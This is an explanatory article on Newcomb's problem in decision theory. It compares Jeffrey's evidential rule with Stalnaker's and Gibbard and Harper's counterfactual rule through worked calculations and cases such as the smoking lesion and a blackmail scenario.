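# Newcomb's problem and the case for counterfactual reasoning in rational choice

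## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. An agent may take one or both of two boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what the agent will do, and has put a million dollars in one box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone. Two rules of choice that each seem almost obviously true then give opposite answers.

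William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the puzzle in 1960. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". It reached a wider public through *Scientific American*, where Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) included Nozick's restatement of the puzzle and comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 taking both. The other 22 writers proposed some form of cheating or held that the problem could not arise.

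Philosophers have kept working on Newcomb's problem because some of them drew a claim about reasoning from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper took the problem to show that a rational agent has to reason causally or with counterfactuals, which are conditionals of the form "if A were the case, S would be". To understand why, we need the exact set-up and the two calculations that people have run on it.

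### The boxes and the conditions

Nozick asked his readers to imagine a Being in whose predictions they have enormous confidence. The Being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. It has correctly predicted many of the agent's past choices, and many other people's choices in this same situation. Box 1 contains $1,000, and Box 2 contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only Box 2. If the Being predicted that the agent would take only Box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that the agent would take both, or would decide by some random event such as a coin toss, it left Box 2 empty.

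Nozick's 1974 restatement makes neither box transparent. Later writers usually make the first box transparent, so the agent can see the thousand dollars, and the second opaque. Taking only the opaque box is called "one-boxing", and taking both is called "two-boxing". There are four possible outcomes.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
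| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Much depends on conditions that the story only partly states. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) spells them out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*: the predictor fills the boxes first, nobody can change the contents later, and the agent has ample time to think but learns of the problem only after the boxes are filled. This order matters because an agent who began deliberating earlier might causally influence the prediction. Several of Gardner's correspondents saw this. They would try to settle on one box if the Being had not yet made its prediction, and would take both if it had done so before they heard of the problem.

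The agent also knows everything about the set-up, including the predictor's accuracy, R, except the prediction. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not look into the future. Nozick set aside backward causation in his original essay, and most later writers have followed him, since the decision would be easy if the agent's choice could affect whether the box had already been filled.

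Neal requires R to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An overall success rate would not be enough. If 95 people in every 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always guesses "both" is right 95% of the time without any skill, and the five one-boxers get nothing.

The agent must also know nothing about itself that would make R the wrong figure for its own case. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, an agent might suspect that it is one of those the predictor gets wrong, but Neal stipulates that it has no such suspicion. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode, and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Whether anything real could meet all these conditions is a separate dispute.

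### What the choice would be worth as news

An agent's *credence* in a claim is its degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Its *conditional probability* for S given A, written P(S|A), is its credence in S on the supposition that A is in fact true:

P(S|A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that it will one-box, and credence 0.45 both that it will one-box and that the million is there. Its conditional probability for the million, given one-boxing, is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9.

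The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, which here is just the dollar amount. The definition leaves open which probability to use when the likelihood of an outcome varies with the act.

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, had proposed one way to value an act in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), four years before Nozick's essay came out. His rule weights each possible payoff by the agent's credence in getting it *conditional on performing the act*, and counts an act as rational if no alternative has a higher weighted average. Nozick presented his problem as a conflict between this rule and a second principle, dominance, as one of the founders of causal decision theory recalls in *Preface to this edition* (2016).

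Decision theorists often call Jeffrey's average the *news value* of an act, V, since it measures how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to perform the act. For a predictor with R = 0.9 the sums, as Neal gives them, are short. If the agent one-boxes, the chance that the predictor foresaw this and supplied the million is 0.9:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

If the agent two-boxes, the million is there only if the predictor slipped, which has a chance of 0.1:

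V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So on Jeffrey's rule one-boxing wins by $799,000. How good does the predictor have to be for that verdict? With R left open,

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

and one-boxing has the higher news value when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000.

Moving the terms in R to one side gives R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. At R = 0.5005, each act has a news value of $500,500.

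This threshold is surprisingly low because the prize is a thousand times the sure sum, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. If T is the sure sum and M is the prize, the threshold is ½ + T/(2M). Even if the prize were just ten times the sure sum, R would only have to exceed 0.55. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the figure of 0.5005 for the original problem and saw no further difficulty. Nozick pointed out that they had assumed that utility rises linearly with money. The threshold is different for an agent who cares less about each further dollar.

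Because the threshold is low, the formal conflict already arises when the predictor's accuracy is only .6, where the news values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Nozick thought that the story needed a near-perfect predictor, and in 1969 he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at .6. Neal thinks that he was mistaken and that many people would still take one. Neither Nozick's presumption nor Neal's opinion settles how people would choose.

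### Dominance, and a student who misuses it

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table. The argument relies on the principle of dominance, which says that an act is better than its rival if it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. It doesn't depend on R, so a more accurate predictor would not weaken it.

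Some of Gardner's correspondents saw taking both boxes as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick thought this was too simple. A person who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, but still thinks it best to take both boxes.

But dominance can lead an agent to a bad choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does better not to study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to a similar case. Each cell in the table below gives the utility of the outcome, then the student's credence in passing or failing conditional on the act in that row.

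| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Does not study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

Not studying has the higher value in each column, 5 rather than 1 if the student passes and −2 rather than −8 if the student fails. But the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without it, and Jeffrey's rule takes account of that. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* singles out this ability to handle states whose probability varies with the act as Jeffrey's improvement on the earlier theory of the statistician Leonard Savage.

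The student went wrong by treating "I will pass" as fixed when comparing acts, even though passing is partly up to the student. Dominance reasoning is safe only where the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has several senses. A state is *logically* independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. It is *probabilistically* independent if supposing the act leaves the agent's credence in the state unchanged, and *causally* independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Passing the exam is logically independent of studying, but it is neither causally nor probabilistically independent, because studying raises the chance of a pass and so is evidence of one. The example therefore cannot show whether the causal or the probabilistic dependence made the student's reasoning bad.

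In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice. Nothing the agent does now can affect them, but with R = 0.9, its credence that the million is there is 0.9 supposing it takes one box and 0.1 supposing it takes both. The argument for taking both boxes therefore works if the restriction on dominance is causal, but repeats the student's mistake if the restriction is probabilistic.

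Redrawing the table does not help. Nozick also set the problem out with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. These columns are probabilistically independent of the choice, because the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent picks. But they are not causally independent of it, because once the contents of the boxes are fixed, the agent's act determines whether the prediction is right. Each table has the kind of independence that the other lacks, so, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, each camp can accuse the other of reasoning like the student.

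One proposal for avoiding the conflict is to use dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and Jeffrey's conditional probabilities when they are not. Nozick formulated this proposal in the 1969 essay but rejected it because he thought what matters is whether the acts influence the states. In 1974 he still found both arguments powerful, and he thought a solution had to explain what is wrong with one of them, not just repeat the other.

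### Two ways to suppose that one acts

To compare acts an agent has to suppose that it performs each in turn, and there is more than one way to suppose something. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, for which Lee Harvey Oswald was arrested. Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, credits it to the philosopher Ernest Adams, who published it in 1970:

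- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first is an *indicative* conditional. To assess it, we add "Oswald didn't do it" to everything else we believe. Since we also believe that somebody shot Kennedy, it follows that somebody else did, so nearly everyone accepts the sentence. The second is a *counterfactual*. To assess it, we consider how that day would have gone without Oswald's shot, and we no longer take Kennedy's death as given. The sentence looks false unless a second gunman was waiting.

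An indicative conditional and its counterfactual counterpart can differ in truth even when the facts are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which Oswald was innocent and a lone fanatic killed Kennedy for deeply idiosyncratic reasons. In that world, it is true that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but false that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

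Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the word "counterfactual" for any proposition of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". The word is a little misleading, because the "if" clause need not be false. One can say that if there had been intensive farming in the Americas before Columbus, it would have changed the landscape in certain ways, and then point to those changes as evidence that there was. Similarly, an agent facing two boxes will perform one of the acts it considers, so one of the "if" clauses will turn out true.

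For most decisions, it makes no practical difference which of the two suppositions is used. A pass is likely if the student studies, and would be likely if the student were to study, because studying produces the result it is evidence for. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it, and conditional probability reflects that evidence too. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should become more confident of heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

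The agent in Newcomb's problem can consider one-boxing using either of two conditionals. The first is the indicative "If I take only the opaque box, the million is in it." On learning that it was going to one-box, the agent would have credence 0.9 that the million was there, and Jeffrey's sum uses that figure. The second is the counterfactual "If I were to take only the opaque box, the million would be in it," which is harder to assess. Suppose the box is in fact empty. Causal decision theorists hold the past fixed when they suppose the act, so they count the counterfactual as false. Some defenders of one-boxing reply that if the agent had been going to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and put the million in the box. Gibbard and Harper hold that a rational agent should ask the counterfactual question about each act it considers, whereas Jeffrey's rule answers the indicative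 one.

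## The causal view: judge an act by what would happen if it were done

The causal rule of choice goes back to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to the Princeton philosopher David Lewis on 21 May 1972. Stalnaker had just come across Nozick's essay. He thought that, without backward causation, the only rational choice was the dominant act, taking both boxes. This seemed to conflict with the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Stalnaker kept the principle but changed the probabilities used to calculate expected utility.

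### Stalnaker's proposal

In 1968 Stalnaker published an account of when a counterfactual is true. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "if A were the case, S would be" is true on this account when S holds in the nearest world where A holds. For example, "If the glass had fallen, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the world where it falls that is otherwise most like ours.

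A counterfactual is therefore something that an agent can have a credence in, like any other claim. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, used that credence to weight the possible outcomes of an act. Let S₁ to Sₙ be outcomes of which exactly one will come about, and write A □→ S for "if A were done, S would hold". The utility of the act is then

u(A) = P(A □→ S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A □→ Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

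The only difference from Jeffrey's rule is that P(A □→ S) has replaced P(S|A).

Stalnaker's reason was that deliberation compares what will happen if the agent does one thing with what would happen if it did another. When P(S|A) is higher than P(S), the agent takes A to be evidence for S, but it needn't believe that A would help bring about S. If it believes that A has no such influence, "only an ostrich" would count the evidence as a reason to do A, because the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stayed the same.

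Stalnaker still thought that conditional probability was the right way to revise beliefs. After taking both boxes, an agent should bet against getting the million, and after taking one box, it should bet on getting it. But he didn't think this gave the two-boxer a reason to wish it had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds on the bet but not the contents of the box.

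He also saw an advantage in having one rule for mixed cases, in which an act is partly a cause of some result and partly a sign of it. The two connections may reinforce each other, conflict or cancel out. Sometimes the agent doesn't know which connection holds. Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic link explains the correlation. This man can have a credence in "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" that takes both hypotheses into account, even though he can't classify his problem as causal or non-causal and then apply the rule for that kind.

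### Two kinds of expected utility

Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal in the paper that they published in 1978. They set two quantities side by side. Let D(O) be the desirability of an outcome O, described fully enough to include everything that the agent cares about. With Σ standing for a sum over all the possible outcomes,

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V is the news value from Jeffrey's rule. Gibbard and Harper called U "utility" and took it to measure how effective an act is in achieving the agent's goals. U is now often called causal expected utility. An agent should choose an act with the highest V according to evidential decision theory, and an act with the highest U according to causal decision theory.

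Gibbard and Harper's formula uses outcomes where Stalnaker's uses states, but this makes no difference if an outcome is just an act together with a state. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that "if A were done, S would hold" and "if A were done, A and S would hold" are the same proposition. Gallow also notes that the earliest versions of the theory relied on counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Later authors introduced the label "causal decision theory".

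The formula for U works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would follow from each act. Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose that, before the toss, there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. An agent who knew this would give both a credence of zero, so the U of taking the bet would be zero, the same as for declining it. By this formula, the agent could rationally take a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

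Later causal theorists changed the formula to deal with chancy outcomes. Such outcomes don't complicate the standard version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

### The causal sum for the two boxes

Let M be the claim that the million is in the opaque box, and p the agent's credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. Since the predictor put the million there if and only if it expected one-boxing, P(M) = p. To calculate U, we need the agent's credence in two counterfactuals: that the million would be there if the agent took one box, and that the million would be there if the agent took both.

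Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out how Gibbard and Harper got from the story to these credences. They defined a state S as causally independent of the choice between acts A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

A state S is causally independent of the choice between acts A and B when doing one rather than the other would make no difference to whether S holds. Gibbard and Harper counted M, the state in which the million is in the opaque box, as causally independent of the agent's choice because the predictor has already acted. So "if the agent took one box, the million would be there" and "if the agent took both boxes, the million would be there" are either both true or both false.

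One of the two describes the act that the agent will in fact perform, and that one is true exactly when the million is there. So the other is also true exactly when the million is there. An agent who follows this reasoning has the same credence in both counterfactuals as in M itself, namely p. The sums are

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

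Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The predictor's accuracy, R, has dropped out of the comparison. It still helps to fix p, together with the agent's opinion about what it is going to do. If c is the agent's credence that it will one-box, then

p = c × R + (1 − c) × (1 − R)

because the predictor can have expected one-boxing either correctly or by mistake. The table takes R = 0.9 and three values of c.

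| Credence that it will one-box | p | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | $140,000 | $141,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | $860,000 | $861,000 |

The news values stay at $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two in every row.

The calculation assumes that the box's contents would be the same whichever act the agent performed. Dorst rejects this assumption on one reading of the predictor's reliability, and the argument depends on which counterfactuals are meant.

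### Why the two probabilities differ

Suppose an agent with R = 0.9 considers itself equally likely to take one box or both. It spreads its credence over four possibilities.

| | Million there | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

We find the conditional probability of the million given one-boxing by crossing out the bottom row and scaling up the top row until it adds up to 1, which gives 0.9.

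To find the probability of the counterfactual, we keep the credence in the bottom row, where the agent takes both boxes, and move it to what would have happened if the agent had taken one. On the causal view, the box would have had the same contents, so each credence moves straight up. The 0.05 in the bottom left joins the 0.45 above it, and the 0.45 in the bottom right joins the 0.05 above it. Each cell in the top row now holds 0.5, so P(one box □→ million) is 0.5, the same as the agent's credence that the million is there.

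Philosophers call this second operation *imaging*. The credences still sum to 1 because all the credence in each possibility moves to exactly one place. In his letter, Stalnaker made this point in general form. For a fixed act A, the numbers P(A □→ S) obey the laws of probability, so they can serve as weights in an expected utility.

The difference comes from the possibilities in which the agent two-boxes, which account for most of its credence in an empty box. When we condition on one-boxing, we discard those possibilities, so the million looks likely. When we use imaging, we also consider what one-boxing would get the agent in those possibilities, which is nothing if the box is empty.

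### Lewis's triviality argument

It is natural to think that there is some other kind of conditional, A → C, whose probability always equals P(C|A). For example, the probability that a die has landed on six *if* it has landed on an even number seems to be just the probability of a six *given* an even number. If there were such a conditional, Jeffrey's rule would also weight outcomes by the probability of a conditional, and the two sides would disagree only about which conditional to use.

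Lewis published a proof in 1976 that there is no such conditional, except in trivial cases. Lewis, in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, later returned to the equation that the proof refutes,

P(A → C) = P(C|A)

taken to hold for every probability function P and for every A and C with P(A) above zero. To refute it, choose an A that might be true with C and might be true without C.

1. Suppose that the agent learns C. Its new credences are also a probability function, so the equation applies to them: P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1.
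2. Suppose instead that it learns that C is false. By the same reasoning, P(A → C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C) = 0.
3. The agent's present credence in A → C must be the average of these two figures, weighted by its credences in C and not-C: P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).
4. But the equation gives P(A → C) = P(C|A). So P(C|A) = P(C).

This would mean that A is never evidence for or against C. That is absurd, because the probability that the die lands on six is 1/6, but it rises to 1/3 given that the die lands on an even number.

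The proof assumes that the conditional expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Philosophers who want to keep a version of the equation can deny this by letting the meaning of "if" vary with the agent's beliefs.

The argument doesn't favour either theory of choice. Jeffrey's rule uses only the ratio P(S and A) / P(A), and its defenders don't have to claim that this ratio is the probability of any proposition. But if a counterfactual expresses a fixed proposition, the argument shows that U and V can't always be equal, whatever account of counterfactuals we adopt. They may still be equal in particular cases, and Gibbard and Harper worked out a condition under which they are.

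### When the two rules agree

They show that P(A □→ S) = P(S|A) whenever the counterfactual A □→ S is probabilistically independent of A. Independence here means that the agent's credence that S would hold if it did A stays the same on the supposition that it does A.

Gibbard and Harper started from two principles, which Fusco sets out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. By modus ponens, if A and A □→ S are both true, so is S. By *conditional excluded middle*, it is always true that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S.

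Suppose that the agent does A. If A □→ S is true, then S is true by modus ponens. If A □→ S is false, then A □→ not-S is true by conditional excluded middle, and S is false by modus ponens. So whenever the agent does A, the counterfactual A □→ S is true exactly when S is. This means that "A, and A □→ S" is true in just the same cases as "A and S", which gives

P(A □→ S | A) = P(A and (A □→ S)) / P(A) = P(A and S) / P(A) = P(S|A)

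If A □→ S is independent of A, the left-hand side equals P(A □→ S), and the result follows. When this holds for every outcome of an act, the act's U and V are equal.

In many everyday decisions, the condition holds, at least roughly. Suppose the student from the last section learns nothing about his ability or the difficulty of the exam from deciding whether to study. Then he also learns nothing about whether he would pass if he studied, or whether he would pass if he didn't. The two rules give the same sums, so he should study under either one.

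In Newcomb's problem the condition fails. The agent with the four credences above has credence 0.5 that it would get the million if it took one box, but this credence is 0.9 given that it does take one box. The act is evidence of what the box contains, and so of which counterfactuals are true. Taking one box would also make the agent more confident that it would get $1,001,000 if it took both, which is part of why one-boxing is good news.

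Conditional excluded middle is the less plausible of the two assumptions. A fair coin that nobody tosses might have landed heads and might have landed tails, and it seems arbitrary to insist that one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis thought this objection was decisive, and Gibbard and Harper also had doubts. But as Fusco explains, the proof needs only the claim that A □→ S and S have the same truth value whenever A is true, which is weaker than conditional excluded middle on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. The formula for U does need conditional excluded middle, because without it the probabilities of the different outcomes may not add up to 1.

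Fusco points out that the equation P(A □→ S | A) = P(S|A) holds whether or not the counterfactual is independent of the act. So if an agent judged each act by the credences in counterfactuals that it would have after learning that it had done that act, it would get exactly the news value. This is uncomfortable for the causal view because those later credences would rest on more information, and agents usually have reason to trust their better-informed future opinions. A causal theorist can reply that this is the same appeal to evidence that they already reject in Newcomb's problem. Fusco leans towards a different answer, that agents may not revise their credences in counterfactuals about chances in the ordinary way, by conditional probability.

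### Which kind of independence dominance needs

If expected utility means U, Nozick's conflict between dominance and expected utility disappears, because a restricted form of dominance follows from maximising U. Suppose that A has a better outcome than B in every state, and that the agent is certain that the states are causally independent of the choice in Gibbard and Harper's sense. Then P(A □→ S) and P(B □→ S) are both equal to P(S) for each state S, just as they were for the million. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

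U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(S) × [D(A and S) − D(B and S)]

Every difference in square brackets is positive, so A has the higher U whatever the agent's credences in the states. In Newcomb's problem, each difference is $1,000.

The student who argued that he need not study can't use this principle. It may well be that he would pass if he studied and would fail if he didn't, so "I will pass" and "I will fail" are not causally independent of his choice. The columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are not causally independent of the agent's choice either.

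Evidential theorists have their own dominance principle. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, then P(S|A) and P(S|B) both equal P(S), and the subtraction works for V in the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the theories by the kind of independence required, with probabilistic independence leading to evidential decision theory and causal independence leading to causal decision theory.

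Defending Gibbard and Harper's view requires showing that probabilistic independence isn't enough. Stalnaker's remark that causal and evidential connections can cancel out suggests how to construct an example. Suppose weak students study more than strong ones, and a student doesn't know which he is. Studying raises any student's chance of passing by 0.2.

| | Chance of passing if he studies | Chance of passing if he doesn't | Share of those who study | Share of those who don't |
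|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Weak student | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The conditional probability of passing given that he studies is 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Given that he doesn't, it is 3/4 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.6. So passing is probabilistically independent of studying. Suppose a pass is worth 100 and studying subtracts 5. Not studying is then better by 5 whether he passes or fails, so by the probabilistic version of dominance he should not study. Not studying also has the higher news value, 60 compared with 55 for studying.

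But studying would help him whether he is strong or weak. If he thinks the two equally likely, his credence is 0.7 that he would pass if he studied and 0.5 that he would pass if he did not. The U of studying is 70 − 5 = 65, and the U of not studying is 50. To a causal theorist, a student who followed the probabilistic principle would be making the same mistake as the original student, in a case where the statistics make it harder to see.

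An evidential theorist can answer that students usually have some idea of how well prepared they are. If this one knew he was weak, his conditional probability of passing would be 0.5 with study and 0.3 without it, so he should then study under Jeffrey's rule as well as the causal one. The same would hold if he knew he was strong. The rules give different answers here only because he doesn't know which he is.

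### What the problem is meant to show about reasoning

People who say that counterfactual reasoning is indispensable to rational choice may have claims of different strengths in mind.

The most modest claim about counterfactual reasoning is that people use it when they make decisions. A traveller choosing between two trains, for example, thinks about when each would arrive if she took it. This is a descriptive claim about psychology, so to test it we would have to observe how people decide. A thought experiment about what an ideally rational agent should do can't establish it.

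A stronger, normative claim is that a correct rule of choice must use counterfactual reasoning. Newcomb's problem is meant to support this claim. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper thought that taking both boxes was rational. Jeffrey's rule, which uses conditional probabilities, recommends taking one box. If we replace those with the probabilities of counterfactuals, the rule recommends taking both, and it still recommends studying to a student who learns nothing new about himself from his decision. If taking both boxes is rational, then Jeffrey's rule is wrong and the counterfactual rule passes this test. But it doesn't follow that every correct rule must use counterfactuals, since some other rule might give the same verdicts without them. And a committed one-boxer will reject the premise that taking both boxes is rational.

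The strongest claim is that reasoning counterfactually is part of what it is to be a rational agent. On this view, someone who never considered what would happen under each alternative wouldn't be deliberating at all. The causal theorist James Joyce comes close to this claim in a passage that Gallow quotes, where he calls decision-making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor" ("subjunctive" here means counterfactual).

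Newcomb's problem gives this last claim much less support. A person who habitually takes everything on offer whenever its value is already fixed would take both boxes without considering a single counterfactual. The causal rule approves of her act, but whether she counts as a rational agent depends on what rational agency is, and Newcomb's problem can't settle that. Gibbard and Harper started from the claim that a rational agent asks the counterfactual question about each act. That claim was normative, but it concerned the agent's thinking as well as the act.

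## Why causal theorists say good news is not a reason to act

Because committed one-boxers reject the causal verdict on Newcomb's problem, causal theorists have looked for decisions with the same structure but a less divisive answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in decisions with this structure an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not promote. This correlation can arise without a predictor if the act and the state have a *common cause*, a factor that produces two events and so correlates them though neither affects the other.

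### Solomon and the smoker

Gibbard and Harper imagine a king, Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife but fears a revolt. He has read that whether a king has charisma depends on his genes and early childhood. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely lose their thrones. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often face successful revolts, but their sneaky, ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not their unjust acts. Solomon doesn't know whether he is charismatic, but he knows that sending for the woman would be unjust.

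If Solomon sends for the woman, he gains evidence that he lacks charisma and therefore that a revolt is likely. If he cares enough about his throne, abstaining has the higher news value. But abstaining can't give him charisma or make a revolt less likely. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if the woman and the throne are all he cares about, he should send for her.

The better-known version concerns smoking. Smoking causes cancer, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that smokers had high cancer rates because a genetic disposition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Philosophers often replace the gene with a lesion and ask what someone who believed the story should do.

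Suppose smoking is worth 10 to the agent and getting cancer is worth −1000. The chance of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the agent smokes. An agent with the lesion can therefore expect 10 − 900 = −890 from smoking and −900 from abstaining. The agent has credence 0.5 that it has the lesion, but 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Each cell below gives the expected value of the act in that state, then the probability of the state conditional on the act.

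| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −890 (0.8) | −90 (0.2) |
| Abstains | −900 (0.2) | −100 (0.8) |

The news values are

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−890) + 0.2 × (−90) = −730

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−900) + 0.8 × (−100) = −260

Abstaining wins by 470. For the causal sums we use the unconditional credence of 0.5 in both rows, since neither act would give the agent a lesion or remove one:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−890) + 0.5 × (−90) = −490

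U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−900) + 0.5 × (−100) = −500

Smoking wins by 10, which is just the pleasure of smoking.

A much weaker correlation would produce the same conflict. If the credence in the lesion is d higher given smoking than given abstaining, the credence in cancer is 0.8d higher, which lowers the news value of smoking by 800d. This outweighs the pleasure of smoking once d exceeds 0.0125. So abstaining would be the better news even if the probability of the lesion were only 0.51 given smoking and 0.49 given abstaining.

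Many people who hesitate over Newcomb's problem find the evidential answer odd in the smoking case, because the agent is sure that smoking would do no harm. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that, under Jeffrey's rule, it should make no difference whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a disposition to it. The tobacco companies assumed that people who believed it was merely an indicator would keep smoking, but people who followed Jeffrey's rule would have quit.

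An evidential theorist could accept that the agent should abstain, but most would rather question the conditional probabilities. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 may be correct for the population but wrong for an agent who has noticed its own craving, because the craving may already provide any evidence that the act would. If so, the evidential theorist can recommend smoking and still take one box. Otherwise, those who think smoking is rational in this story need another reason for treating the two cases differently.

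### Managing the news

Lewis gave a general diagnosis of such cases in 1981, charging that Jeffrey's rule recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. The smoker who abstains arranges to receive good news about the lesion, but abstaining doesn't affect whether the lesion is there. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the same complaint to the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, and adds a case of blackmail in which managing the news costs a lot of money.

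An agent fears a scandal that would cost it far more than $100 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour finds out whether the scandal is coming. The researcher then sends a message demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows all this when the message arrives. Given that it pays, there is no scandal, so paying has the higher news value. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal and loses the agent $100 million.

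Lewis's charge is ambiguous in a way that helps the evidential theorist. News value measures how much the agent would welcome the *truth* of a claim, not the pleasure of believing it. Taking a pill that made the agent believe the million was there, without being evidence that it was, would have no more news value than taking any other pill. An agent that one-boxes on Jeffrey's rule wants a million dollars and isn't trying to deceive itself. Lewis can still object that the agent chooses an act for what it indicates about matters outside the agent's control. An evidential theorist can reply that this is a good reason to choose it, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

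The blackmail case is harder to answer in this way, because the agent's own rule favors a different choice before any message arrives. At that point, a firm policy of refusing has the higher news value, since an agent with that policy loses money only if there is a scandal, while an agent with a policy of paying also loses $100 million when there isn't one. The evidential agent would therefore like to bind itself to refuse, but it pays when the message arrives if it hasn't been able to do so.

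Evidential reasoning can also lead an agent to interfere with its own reasons. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells considers someone who should study for a test, doesn't want to, and looks for an action that would make it true that they shouldn't study. Wells suggests that this "rationalization" is impossible, but shows that it would be possible, and sometimes advisable, if evidential decision theory were true.

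Examples like these may support the charge better than Newcomb's problem does. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about evidential decision theory but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Other theories also recommend one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to managing the news.

### Advice from someone who can see the money

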